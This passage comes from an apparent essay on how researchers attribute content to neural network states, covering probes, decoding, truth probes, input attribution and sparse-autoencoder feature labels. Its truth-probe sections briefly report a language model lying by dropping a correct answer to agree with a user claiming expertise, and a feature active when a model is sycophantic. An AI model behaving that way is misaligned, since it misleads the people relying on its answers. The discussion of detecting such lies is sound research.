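The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could learn nearly any assignment of tags to words. Its accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered accuracy and made the probe much more selective.

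Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). The first layer may have scored higher only because probes can identify the current word more easily from it. This is a problem for arguments that compare layers by accuracy alone, like the one about BERT.

A control task can detect a probe that memorises, but not one that relies on a real property of the input other than the one named by the label. Much recent work is about this second problem. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained probes to predict language learners' proficiency from activations on their writing. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the probes averaged 0.587 on texts from the training distribution and 0.379 on texts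 from outside it. The paper argues that the probes relied partly on the texts' language and topic. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore prioritises performance on unfamiliar kinds of data over performance on familiar kinds.

### A second property that fits the data

Suppose that a researcher has 1,000 photographs, and that horses and fences usually appear together:

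| | Fence | No fence |
|---|---|---|
| **Horse** | 475 | 25 |
| **No horse** | 25 | 475 |

The two properties agree on 950 photographs. A state that depends only on whether there is a fence will therefore score 95% as a horse detector, although it is wrong about all 50 photographs where the properties differ. Testing the probe on 300 photographs set aside at random wouldn't reveal this. About 15 of them would have a horse without a fence or a fence without a horse, so the score would again be about 95%. A control task wouldn't reveal it either, because the probe hasn't memorised anything.

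A state that tracked horses but failed at random one time in twenty would also score 95%. But it would be right on about 47 or 48 of the 50 unusual photographs, while the fence state would be wrong on all of them. These photographs make up 5% of the data but contain nearly all the evidence about which label is correct. If the researcher collected a new set with 250 photographs in each cell of the table, the unreliable horse state would still score about 95%, while the fence state would drop to 50%.

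She can do this only if she has thought of fences. Even a perfect score on the new set would not rule out that the state tracked saddles, or the outline of a horse, if those always appeared with horses in her photographs.

### What decoding measures in neuroscience

Neuroscientists use the same method on brain activity and call it decoding. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) distinguish four things researchers might show about a neural response *r* and a feature *s*. The response is sensitive to *s* if it carries information about *s*, and specific to *s* if *s* explains most of its variation. It is invariant to another feature *n* if *n* makes no further difference to it once *s* is fixed. It is functional if later processes use the information it carries about *s*.

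They define sensitivity as *I*(*s*; *r*) / *H*(*s*). *H*(*s*) is the uncertainty about the feature before seeing the response, and *I*(*s*; *r*) is how much of that uncertainty the response removes. In the example with 1,000 photographs, half contain a horse, so *H*(*s*) is 1 bit. The fence state removes about 0.71 bits, so its sensitivity to horses is about 0.71.

A researcher can check whether this sensitivity comes only from fences by calculating it with fences held fixed, as *I*(*s*; *r* | *n*) / *H*(*s* | *n*). For the fence state this is 0, because the state carries no information about horses among photographs with a fence, or among those without one. For a perfect horse detector it would be 1. Pohl and colleagues give a similar example, a brain response that seems to represent whether an apple is ripe. If the experiment uses only apples that redden as they ripen, the response might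 represent their colour instead.

Decoding accuracy measures only how sensitive a response is to a feature, and gives only a lower bound on that sensitivity. If a decoder does better than chance, the response carries some information about the feature, but a decoder may fail because it is too simple or has too little data. Comparing accuracy across features is also risky, because higher accuracy for horses than for fences may just mean that the fence decoder was poorly trained.

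When people say that a later stage of vision represents objects, they usually mean something other than sensitivity. No stage in a chain of processing can carry more information about the scene than the stage before it, so earlier stages are at least as sensitive to whether an object is a face or a house. Later stages tend to be more specific to the kind of object and less affected by such things as its orientation, as Pohl and colleagues explain, but decoding accuracy doesn't measure either difference.

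A decoder's accuracy also doesn't show whether the brain uses the decoded information. Activity might spill over from one brain area into a neighbouring area that plays no part in recognising ripe apples, and a decoder could still read ripeness from the second area. Some researchers use only linear decoders, on the assumption that a single later neuron could read whatever a linear decoder can. This makes it more plausible that the brain uses the information, but doesn't test whether it does.

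### Harding's conditions

Harding's first condition for representation is that a pattern of activations carries information about a property, and a successful probe is enough to show this. Her second is that the network uses this information for its task. A researcher can test this by removing the information, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the output gets worse.

Nobody knows how the later layers read the property, so Harding trains several probes that are simple enough to be plausible stand-ins for those layers. An acceptable intervention makes all of these probes' predictions about the property less certain and hardly changes what similar probes predict about other properties.

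Her third condition is that the pattern could misrepresent the property. She imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that someone proposes this is because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. A researcher could test the explanation by changing the activations until the stand-in probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, again without disturbing their other predictions. If the explanation is right, BERT should become more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

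### Removing a property by projection

Iterative null-space projection is a common way to remove a property from a network's activations. A researcher trains a linear probe, deletes the part of the activations that the probe uses, and repeats this with new probes until linear probes no longer succeed. Harding points out that a non-linear probe can sometimes still recover the property. The network could also go on using the property if later layers process it non-linearly.

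The projection can also damage other information. In a simplified case with two dimensions, the horse probe reads the direction (1, 0) and the fence probe reads (0.6, 0.8). A photograph at the point (2, −1) has a fence score of 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, so the fence probe correctly detects a fence. Removing the horse direction moves the photograph to (0, −1). Its fence score falls to −0.8, and the probe no longer detects the fence. If the network had relied only on information about fences, its output could get worse, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that it had used information about horses.

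Harding adds that the method leaves the linear probe completely uncertain, which is more than a test of use requires, since the probe only has to become less certain. She still thinks the method gives rough evidence of use. She allows that there may be no fact about which of two properties the state represents if they are so closely correlated that nobody can change one without changing the other.

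### Which conditions depend on a theory of content

Harding doesn't offer her conditions as necessary and sufficient. She hopes that defenders of different theories of content, including teleological and functional-role theories, will adapt them. Anyone who wants a theory-independent method needs to know which of the conditions would still apply if those theories were false.

The information condition fits tracking theories best. Mendelovici thinks that nothing is red, but that people's experiences represent redness. If nothing is red, everything has the same value for redness, so there is no uncertainty for a state to remove and no state can carry information about redness. Someone who accepts her view must therefore reject information as a general requirement for representation, although it may still be good evidence in cases where the property exists.

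The use condition isn't neutral either, because a purely informational theory can give content to a state that affects nothing. *Representation in large language models* also objects that Harding defines use relative to a particular task. The paper calls this reasonable for testing a language model but says a general account of representation should avoid it.

The possibility of error comes closest to being common to all theories of content, since most theorists at least try to allow for it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* notes that information in Dretske's sense can't be false, so a theory that simply equated content with such information would rule out misrepresentation.

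Harding's test for error is more controversial than the condition itself. It counts a state as a misrepresentation only if correcting the state improves the system's output. The test would therefore miss Mendelovici's clear cases of reliable misrepresentation. In one, an owner wrongly sees their car as red, but seeing it accurately might not help them find it faster.

### Telling a mistake from a broader concept

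A network's errors are a particular problem for probes, because researchers score probes against what is actually in the picture. In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, John Wentworth and Steve Petersen imagine a network that removes noise from images and has a vector for horses. In their example, a noisy picture of a cow at night activates this vector, so the network turns the cow into a horse.

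Suppose a vector is active for horses and also for cows at night. A researcher looking for a vector that is active exactly when a horse is present will reject this one, or decide that it mixes unrelated concepts. This is the disjunction problem again. Correlations can't solve it, because the same pictures would produce the same activations whether the vector represents "horse", sometimes mistakenly, or represents "horse or cow at night", always correctly.

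Wentworth and Petersen suggest looking at what training optimised the vector to do, as a teleological theory would, though Wentworth isn't sure this is the right approach. One commenter objected that if no cow at night appeared during the relevant history, nothing would have selected against responding to one.

Another commenter replied that the error shows in a system's later predictions. If someone sees a dark shape at night, confidently expects a torch to reveal a horse, and then sees a cow, she was wrong. If she thinks a brown coat and black and white patches are equally likely, "horse or cow at night" may accurately describe what she thought. For the noise-removing network, a researcher could photograph the same animal in daylight and compare the photograph with the image the network produced.

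This reply seems right, and it doesn't depend on a theory about the network's training. But it goes beyond correlation, because it uses the vector's later effects as evidence of its content. It also works better for a whole system than for one of its parts. A commenter pointed out that a network could recognise objects perfectly with parts that respond to odd combinations, such as horses, cows at night, submarines and the back legs of tarantulas, as long as other parts narrowed the possibilities. The network's predictions would then be correct even when one of these parts had responded to a cow, so a researcher would need interventions to learn what that part contributed.

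The probe might also be the source of an apparent mistake. It could respond to a cow at night when the state the network uses to recognise horses does not. Williams and colleagues recommend learning how a model works by studying edge cases and the pattern of its failures. Here, the researcher could check whether the network treats cows at night as horses in the same photographs where the probe does. If so, the mistake is probably the network's.

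### Probes for truth

Truth is a useful test case because a reliable probe for it might detect when a language model outputs a statement that it represents as false. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether a statement was true. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that these classifiers failed on negated versions of the same statements. The classifiers might have learned some other property that correlates with truth in simple affirmative sentences.

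Poulis and colleagues examined this failure layer by layer in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on others such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on negated statements was about 0, so they systematically classified true negations as false and vice versa.

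A state that registered only whether the city and the country belong together would behave this way. It would respond strongly to both "Paris is in France", which is true, and "Paris is not in France", which is false. Poulis and colleagues don't test this explanation, but they find that in early layers, a direction whose relation to truth reverses under negation accounts for more of the difference between true and false statements than a direction whose relation to truth stays the same. In the middle layers, the second direction accounts for more, and probes trained there on affirmative statements also work on negated ones.

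Truth probes do much worse when the model has to count. One set of statements had the form "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these statements reached an AUROC of 0.82, so some information about their truth was available. A probe trained on similar statements with only two cities reached 0.57 on the longer lists. Probes trained on single sums also got worse on calculations with two or three operations. The more difficult statements are also longer, and the experiments covered only models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters, so it isn't clear how far these results extend.

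### Is there one truth direction?

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that a general truth direction may exist even when a probe fails to generalise, because training on one kind of statement may fail to find it. They tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on truths of definition, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds and ethical behaviour. Probes trained on any one of these worked well on the others.

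The probes failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In one, the model dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the other, the model was told to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expected false statements and true ones counted as lies. A single probe trained on all the sets did well on all of them, which Ying and colleagues take to show that general truth directions exist.

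The second kind of lying complicates this conclusion. The labels reverse there, so a probe that tracked only truth should score close to 0, and one that tracked only what the user expected should score close to 1, but the actual score is close to neither. The joint probe also had to put true statements in the honest class for ordinary statements and in the lying class here, so it can't be detecting truth alone. Its test data came from the same sets as its training data, so its success doesn't show that it would work on a new kind of statement.

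The two studies also differ in how they compare directions. Poulis and colleagues found that asking the model "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements made the new probe directions almost perpendicular to the old ones. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that match and 0 for perpendicular ones. Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosine similarity is a fairly poor guide to whether a probe will transfer, because it gives equal weight to dimensions in which the activations hardly vary. They used this version instead:

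cos<sub>Σ</sub>(*a*, *b*) = *a*<sup>T</sup>Σ*b* / √(*a*<sup>T</sup>Σ*a* × *b*<sup>T</sup>Σ*b*)

Here *a* and *b* are the two probe directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. In their data, this measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Two probes with low cosine similarity can therefore still respond to nearly the same thing. Poulis and colleagues also found sharp drops in some layers when they tested transfer directly, and those results are better evidence that the instruction changed what the probes had found.

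### Truth and belief

A direction that tracks truth perfectly might still not represent the model's beliefs. Suppose a model believes Sydney is the capital of Australia. A probe that detects the model's beliefs should label "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true, but anyone scoring the probe against the facts will count that label as an error. Where the model is mistaken, a probe's accuracy is therefore evidence that it has not found the model's beliefs.

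Herrmann and Levinstein's later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, includes accuracy and use among its requirements. Beliefs should generally carry information about the world by being true, and a model should behave worse as its beliefs become less accurate. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that use is hard to check in a language model, because nobody knows the overall procedure that leads from the model's beliefs to its outputs.

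In Ying and colleagues' experiments, steering along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, but steering along the general direction made it slightly worse. They suggest that the general direction may play no part in producing truthful answers. If so, it carries information that the model doesn't use, and would not represent truth under Harding's conditions. On a purely informational theory, it could still represent truth. Ying and colleagues' use of the term "truth direction" doesn't settle whether it does, because they define these directions only by what probes can read from them.

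### Bringing a probe up to the standard

The first condition of the three-part standard, that the verdict must not come from a theory of content, means a researcher can't simply label a state with whatever a probe shows it correlates with best. She should compare the correlation with other evidence, especially the network's own mistakes and its later predictions. For truth probes, this means including statements the model gets wrong and recording whether the probe's direction follows the facts or the model's answers.

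The verdict must also be able to contradict any theory, including the researcher's own. Before training the probe, she should name at least one rival label, collect examples where the labels disagree, and write down which results would count against the label she prefers. For horses and fences, the set with 250 photographs in each cell would work. Suppose the state followed fences, but whenever it was active the network predicted a mane and hooves, and was wrong when the photograph showed a fence but no horse. This would be some evidence that the state represents horses even though it tracks fences, which a simple tracking theory doesn't allow.

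The third condition is a separate reason to trust the method. As with role tests, researchers could look for such a reason by trying the method on states whose content rival theories agree about. A commenter on Wentworth and Petersen's post suggested producing such states by training small networks in a way that favours imperfect detectors. For example, researchers could penalise a network much more for missing a horse than for a false alarm. The network should then develop a state that responds to doubtful shapes, and later layers that respond as if a horse were there. Theories based on training and theories based on use would probably agree that this state represents horses and is often wrong.

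The researchers could mix these networks with others trained on pictures where fences are the only reliable clue to the right answer. Colleagues who don't know which network is which could then judge each one using probes and the checks above, and the researchers could measure how often they are right. To apply the result to language models, they would have to repeat the test with different layers and prompts, since both changed what the truth probes found.

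## Feature attribution and the labelling of internal features

Researchers must choose a property before they can train a probe for it. Two other practices, both called feature attribution, don't require this. Input attribution scores the parts of an input, while feature labelling gives a unit or direction inside the network a description, such as "horses". Only labels attribute content, although people sometimes read input scores as if they did too.

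### Scoring the parts of an input

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed integrated gradients in 2017. The method compares an input *x* with a baseline *x′*, such as a black image, and moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line. At each point on the line, it measures how fast the output *F* rises as part *i* of the input increases. The score for part *i* is the average of these rates, multiplied by how far that part moved:

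IG<sub>i</sub>(*x*) = (*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x′*<sub>i</sub>) × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂*F*(*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*)) / ∂*x*<sub>i</sub> dα

The scores for all the parts add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*), a property called completeness. If a classifier's output for "horse" is 0.9 for a photograph and 0.1 for a black image, the pixel scores add up to 0.8.

The scores depend on the baseline. A pixel that is black in both the baseline and the input image scores zero because its value doesn't change between them. With a black baseline, the coat of a black horse therefore scores almost zero, even if the network recognised the horse by its coat.

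Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley used them to divide a team's winnings among its members. Here, the parts of the input are the team. A researcher starts from the baseline, adds the parts one at a time, and notes how much the output changes when part *i* arrives. The Shapley value is the average of this change over all *n*! orders in which she could add *n* parts:

φ<sub>i</sub> = (1/*n*!) × Σ<sub>π</sub> [*F*(*P*<sub>π</sub> with *i*) − *F*(*P*<sub>π</sub>)]

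π stands for an order and *P*<sub>π</sub> for the parts added before *i* in that order. Shapley values are complete too, because the changes in each order add up to the whole difference from the baseline. Ten parts can be ordered in more than three million ways, so methods such as SHAP usually estimate the average.

### Two networks with the same scores

Suppose *x*<sub>1</sub> is 1 if a photograph shows a mane and 0 if it doesn't, and *x*<sub>2</sub> is defined the same way for hooves. One network computes *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, which is 1 when both are present. Another computes *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, which is 1 when at least one is present.

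| Input | "Both present" | "Either present" |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients follows the points (α, α). Along this line, the output of the "both" network rises with *x*<sub>1</sub> at the rate α, and the output of the "either" network rises at the rate 1 − α. As α goes from 0 to 1, each rate averages one half. The same is true for *x*<sub>2</sub>, so the mane and the hooves each score one half in both networks.

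Shapley values give the same result. In the "both" network, the mane changes the output by 0 if it is added first and by 1 if it is added second. In the "either" network, it changes the output by 1 if it is added first and by 0 if it is added second. The average is one half in each network.

This follows because the methods give equal scores to parts that play interchangeable roles, and completeness makes the two scores add up to 1. Any network that treats the two parts alike and whose output goes from 0 to 1 will get the same scores, including one that averages its inputs.

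But the two outputs might well differ in content, since one could represent *mane and hooves* and the other *mane or hooves*. This is close to the disjunction problem, and the scores don't help with it. A researcher could tell the networks apart with a photograph that shows a mane but no hooves. The mane would then score 0 in the "both" network and 1 in the "either" network. But the outputs would also be 0 and 1, so she wouldn't need the scores.

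Researchers can also score each part of an input by its effect on an internal unit instead of on the network's output. For a photograph, the scores show which parts made the unit more active than it was on the baseline input. If the highest scores fall on a horse's legs, the unit might represent legs, horses, running or vertical edges. The scores can suggest where to look for the unit's content, but they don't show how the network combines the parts, and attributing content to the unit usually depends on knowing that.

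### Random weights and impossibility theorems

Input scores might not reflect what a network has learned. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and comparing the maps of pixel scores before and after. With some methods, such as guided backpropagation, the maps hardly changed even though the network could no longer classify anything. They still showed the outline of the object, as an edge detector would. Maps based on plain gradients did change. The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels as another way to test whether a map depends on what the network learned.

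A method that fails these checks can't provide good evidence of what a trained network represents. But passing them isn't enough, because a method can respond to changes in the weights and still give the "both" and "either" networks the same scores.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more general result about attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. For a broad range of models, which easily includes neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. This holds for describing a model's behaviour near a given input and for finding out whether the model relies on a spurious feature.

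Two models with one input each show how this can happen. Let *F*(*x*) = *x* and *G*(*x*) = 3*x* − 2*x*². Both go from 0 at the baseline *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1, so any method that satisfies completeness gives the input a score of 1 in both cases. But at *x* = 1, a small increase in *x* raises *F* and lowers *G*. The score doesn't show this difference, but running each model again with a slightly larger input would. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend defining the question first, because repeated runs of the model can then outperform many complex attribution methods.

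The theorems show that the scores can fail, but the scores can still work well for some models. For example, if a model is just a weighted sum of its inputs, the scores reveal its behaviour completely.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, shows that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" means that it orders every pair of inputs. Suppose that horses and fences nearly always appear together, and that two equally accurate networks rely on different ones. A ranking that is faithful to both networks must change from one to the other, so it isn't stable. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to know which inputs matter in general, but it matters less for claims about content, because those concern a particular network, and another network's states might really represent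 something else.

### From a direction to a label

To label features, researchers first need some features to label, and they usually get them from a sparse autoencoder. It takes the activations *h* of one layer and computes

*z* = *f*(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*h* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>), and then *ĥ* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*z* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>.

The encoder, *W*<sub>enc</sub>, determines when each unit in *z* is active. The decoder, *W*<sub>dec</sub>, gives each unit a direction in the network's activation space. In the standard version, training minimises ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖<sub>1</sub>. The first term makes the rebuilt activations, *ĥ*, close to the originals, *h*, and the second keeps most units at zero. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* describes a 34-million-unit autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet, in which only about 100 units are active at a time.

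Nobody can label millions of units by hand, so a language model does it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical procedure:

1. For each unit, they collected up to 15 passages that activated it most strongly.
2. They asked GPT-4o-mini to write a short description of what these passages had in common.
3. They gave the description to a separate copy of GPT-4o-mini, along with 50 other passages that activated the unit and 50 random ones that didn't.
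4. The copy predicted which passages activated the unit, and the share it got right was the label's score.

Guessing gives a score of 0.5. Some researchers ask the second model to identify the individual words that activate the unit, or to predict how strongly each word does so.

A label can score well without being precise. Suppose a unit responds only to horses and the language model labels it "animals". All 50 active passages mention an animal, so the label is right for all of them. If one random passage in twenty mentions an animal, the label is also right for about 47 of the 50 silent passages, which gives it a score of about 0.97. As with probes, a label can also score well if it names something that usually accompanies the real trigger.

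*Semantic Regexes* (2025) reports that tests like this favour labels that are slightly too broad, and uses another test that penalises them. A language model writes new passages from the label, and the researcher checks whether they activate the unit. In an example from *SAEExplainer* (2026), a public directory had labelled a feature as web development instructions, but passages written from that label didn't activate it at all. Passages about the programming language Dart that named some of its components activated it strongly. Another feature had the label "third-person singular verbs", but its trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles.

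The choice of score matters most for rare concepts. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) simulates a neuron active for 5% of images and a concept present in 0.1%. The two agree on about 95% of the images, mostly because the neuron is silent and the concept is absent. Yet the concept appears in fewer than 2% of the images that activate the neuron. Testing equal numbers of active and silent examples, as Korznikov and colleagues did, avoids this particular error.

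### Labels that depend on the examples

A label also depends on which texts the researcher searched for examples. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in BERT's last layer. The sentences from Quora were questions about the meanings of songs. Those from Wikipedia described events and began with a date. In those from a collection of novels, characters pulled out objects, such as a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket and a walkie-talkie from a coat.

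Across four datasets, the neurons examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each, although the top sentences from any one dataset would have supported a confident label. Random directions looked just as meaningful as neurons. Two annotators both found a pattern in the top ten sentences for 80% of the neurons and 82% of the random directions, but for only 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences.

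Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Each dataset occupies its own region of the space, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The ten sentences farthest along a direction are therefore likely to be near one another and have something in common, whether or not the direction is meaningful. But they also found directions along which particular words became steadily more or less frequent, so not every pattern was accidental.

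*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that scores fell when the test used only random passages, without adding the ones that activated a feature most. The learned features still scored higher than the alternatives, so their labels contained some information about weaker activations.

Yan and colleagues measure some of this instability by resampling the test images many times and reporting the set of labels that might be correct, rather than a single best label. They also prove limits on the error in a label's score. With 10,000 images and 1,000 candidate labels, every label's estimated accuracy is within about 2.3 percentage points of its true value, with 95% confidence. But the guarantee applies only to new images from the same source, so someone who had seen only the Quora questions couldn't have used it to predict that the novels would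 suggest another label.

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested existing labels on texts that differ in form but not in meaning. Serbian is useful for this because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert one into the other without loss. Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian and selected features of the model Gemma-3-27B that responded to both an English sentence and a reworded Russian translation of it. He kept those whose labels described a subject, such as "Olympic athletes", and counted how often they failed to respond to other versions of the same sentence:

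| Version of the sentence | Misses at layer 16 | Misses at layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

The selection makes the English and Russian figures look somewhat better, because the features had already responded to close versions of those sentences. It can't explain the difference between the two Serbian alphabets, which weren't used in the selection.

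Karne suggests reading a label as a claim about how a feature behaves on the kinds of text the model has seen most. But some of the misses could be the network's own mistakes. A person who knows what an athlete is can still overlook a mention of one in a language she reads badly. To check, a researcher could ask the model questions about the Serbian sentence. If it answers as though the sentence didn't mention athletes, the feature may represent athletes and have failed to detect them. If it answers correctly, the information probably took another route. Karne notes that a more general feature might respond in place of the one that didn't.

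### Good labels for random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea behind Adebayo's check to feature labels. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. For each autoencoder, they labelled and scored 100 features. The scores for the trained and random models were similar in many settings, and in the largest model the curves overlapped. As a control, they replaced each word's vector with fresh noise every time the word occurred, and the scores fell nearly to chance.

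The labels for the random models may be accurate. Each word enters a model as its own vector, and multiplying the vectors by random weights doesn't erase the differences between them. If a vector *h* is a sum of a few directions, multiplying it by a weight matrix *W* gives a sum of the same number of transformed directions, which an autoencoder can often find. A unit might therefore respond reliably to "horse" in a network that can't use the word, and "the word *horse*" would accurately describe what activates it.

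Whether the unit represents the word depends on the theory of content. On a purely informational theory it may, since it carries information about which word occurred. On a teleological theory that relies on training, it represents nothing, because the network is untrained. The scores can't decide between these theories, because they are highest for whatever label best predicts when a unit is active, which is close to the content that a simple informational theory assigns. A method that always favours one theory's answer fails the second condition of the standard, that a verdict must be able to contradict any theory.

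Label scores can still detect differences between some networks. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the scores clearly separated trained one-layer models from random ones, and they found a larger gap in their own smallest models. Autoencoders also found much more meaningful structure in models trained on chess than in random models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a score of 0.866 for neurons in a model designed to keep most of them inactive, compared with 0.667 for an ordinary model of the same width.

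Heap and colleagues also found a difference that the scores didn't reflect. Features in the random models tended to respond to one word or a few, while features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect if they concerned something more abstract. The researchers claim only that a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders find something real in trained models, not that autoencoders find nothing real there.

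Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, they kept the decoder's directions close to their random starting points, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The labels scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. This version also did about as well at editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still having Parisians speak French.

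This comparison is only limited evidence against the labels. A direction can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a quite different direction, which leaves room for learning. More importantly, the labels describe when units are active, which depends on the encoder, and the encoder's weights could change freely during training. With the encoder frozen at random values, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. A good label can therefore reflect something learned about when a unit is active, but separate evidence is needed to show that the unit's decoder direction has the same content and can be treated as the vehicle.

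In a more worrying test, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some common and others rare. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, even though their reconstructions accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders mostly found the most frequently active directions, so labelling their units would leave out nearly all the rare ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) adds that some standard measures of quality get worse as an autoencoder trains, which makes it hard to know what they measure.

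### What kind of content a label names

Even with an accurate label, researchers may not know what kind of content a feature has. Chalmers distinguishes finding the concepts that a system uses, such as *cat* or *Golden Gate Bridge*, from finding its attitudes to propositions, such as a belief that the bridge is large. Unlike a concept, a proposition can be true or false. If researchers find that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a system, they don't know whether it represents *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. They also don't know whether the system has this as a goal or is only considering it.

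Researchers use "feature" for several kinds of thing. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers discusses several features from Claude 3 Sonnet. One responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, which is an object, although other bridges can activate it too. Another responds to unsafe code, and its content might be the proposition that this code is unsafe. A third is active when the model is being sycophantic. That may be a fact about the model's behaviour rather than something the model represents, since a person can flatter someone without having a concept of flattery. He adds that some features might correspond to attitudes, such as uncertainty. He uses "feature" neutrally for all these cases, which is reasonable as long as nobody assumes that every feature label names a content.

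The distinction affects what counts as an error. Suppose that a feature labelled "horses" is active when a model reads "There are no horses on the island". If the feature represents the property of being a horse, nothing has gone wrong, because the sentence is about horses. If it represents the proposition that a horse is present, the model has misrepresented the island. The label fits both readings, and so would most of the feature's top examples. Other sentences can separate them:

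| Sentence | The property of being a horse | That a horse is present | The word "horse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A horse grazed by the gate." | active | active | active |
| "A mare grazed by the gate." | active | active | silent |
| "There are no horses on the island." | active | silent | active |
| "She hung the shirt on a clothes horse." | silent | silent | active |

These predictions assume that the feature works perfectly. One surprising response could be a mistake, but a consistent pattern across many such sentences would be good evidence for one column over the others. The second and third rows are the most useful, but a random sample of passages might contain very few sentences like them.

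Single features may also be the wrong place to look for propositions. Chalmers thinks an autoencoder could not have a unit for every proposition, because there are too many. A model more plausibly combines its states for *Australia* and *hot* into a representation that Australia is hot. He cites work in which researchers found names and countries with separate probes, then used another probe to find which name went with which country. A list of active labels doesn't include these pairings, so it would be the same for "Greg lives in Italy and Maria lives in Spain" as for the sentence with the countries swapped.

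### Turning either practice into a check on content

Input scores could help with a check if researchers used them to design tests instead of treating them as results. If the scores for an internal unit are highest on a mane and hooves, a researcher can write down two rival labels, *mane and hooves* and *mane or hooves*, before examining more photographs. She can then remove the mane from some photographs and the hooves from others. The unit's responses to these edited photographs are direct evidence about which label is right.

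The researcher needs to fix labels before testing them, as in Karne's study. If a language model rewrites a label whenever a new example contradicts it, the label will just describe the unit's activity so far, and no result could count against it. The researcher also needs a rival label for comparison, as she does with a probe. A score above 0.9 for "horses" is weak evidence for that label if "farms" scores about the same on the same passages.

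She could replace the 50 random silent passages with ones that separate the rivals, such as descriptions of stables without horses or of horses in cities, and sentences like those in the table. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) used a similar approach at an earlier stage, when choosing labels for neurons in image networks, and found that including contrasting images along with the ones that activated a neuron consistently led to more accurate labels. This improves the guess but, unlike fixing the label in advance, doesn't test it, so researchers would still need to test the label on new cases.

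Even a perfect description of what activates a feature would leave out what the network does with it. *Semantic Regexes* tests this by having a language model judge whether a label fits the text a model writes when researchers strengthen the feature rather than remove it. Evidence about what activates a feature often conflicts with evidence about its effect on the output. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, cite a study in which few features scored well on both. In their own experiments, strengthening a feature labelled as an AI's disclaimers about itself made one model write like a contemplative philosopher instead, though often not very coherently.

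Some of these disagreements will come from unnaturally strong interventions, which researchers can check for by testing smaller changes within the feature's normal range. If a disagreement remains, recording it only as a bad label would be a mistake. The feature could be a mismatch case, responding to one thing while the network uses it as a sign of another, like the temperature unit in the weather network.

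## The board state in Othello networks under each test

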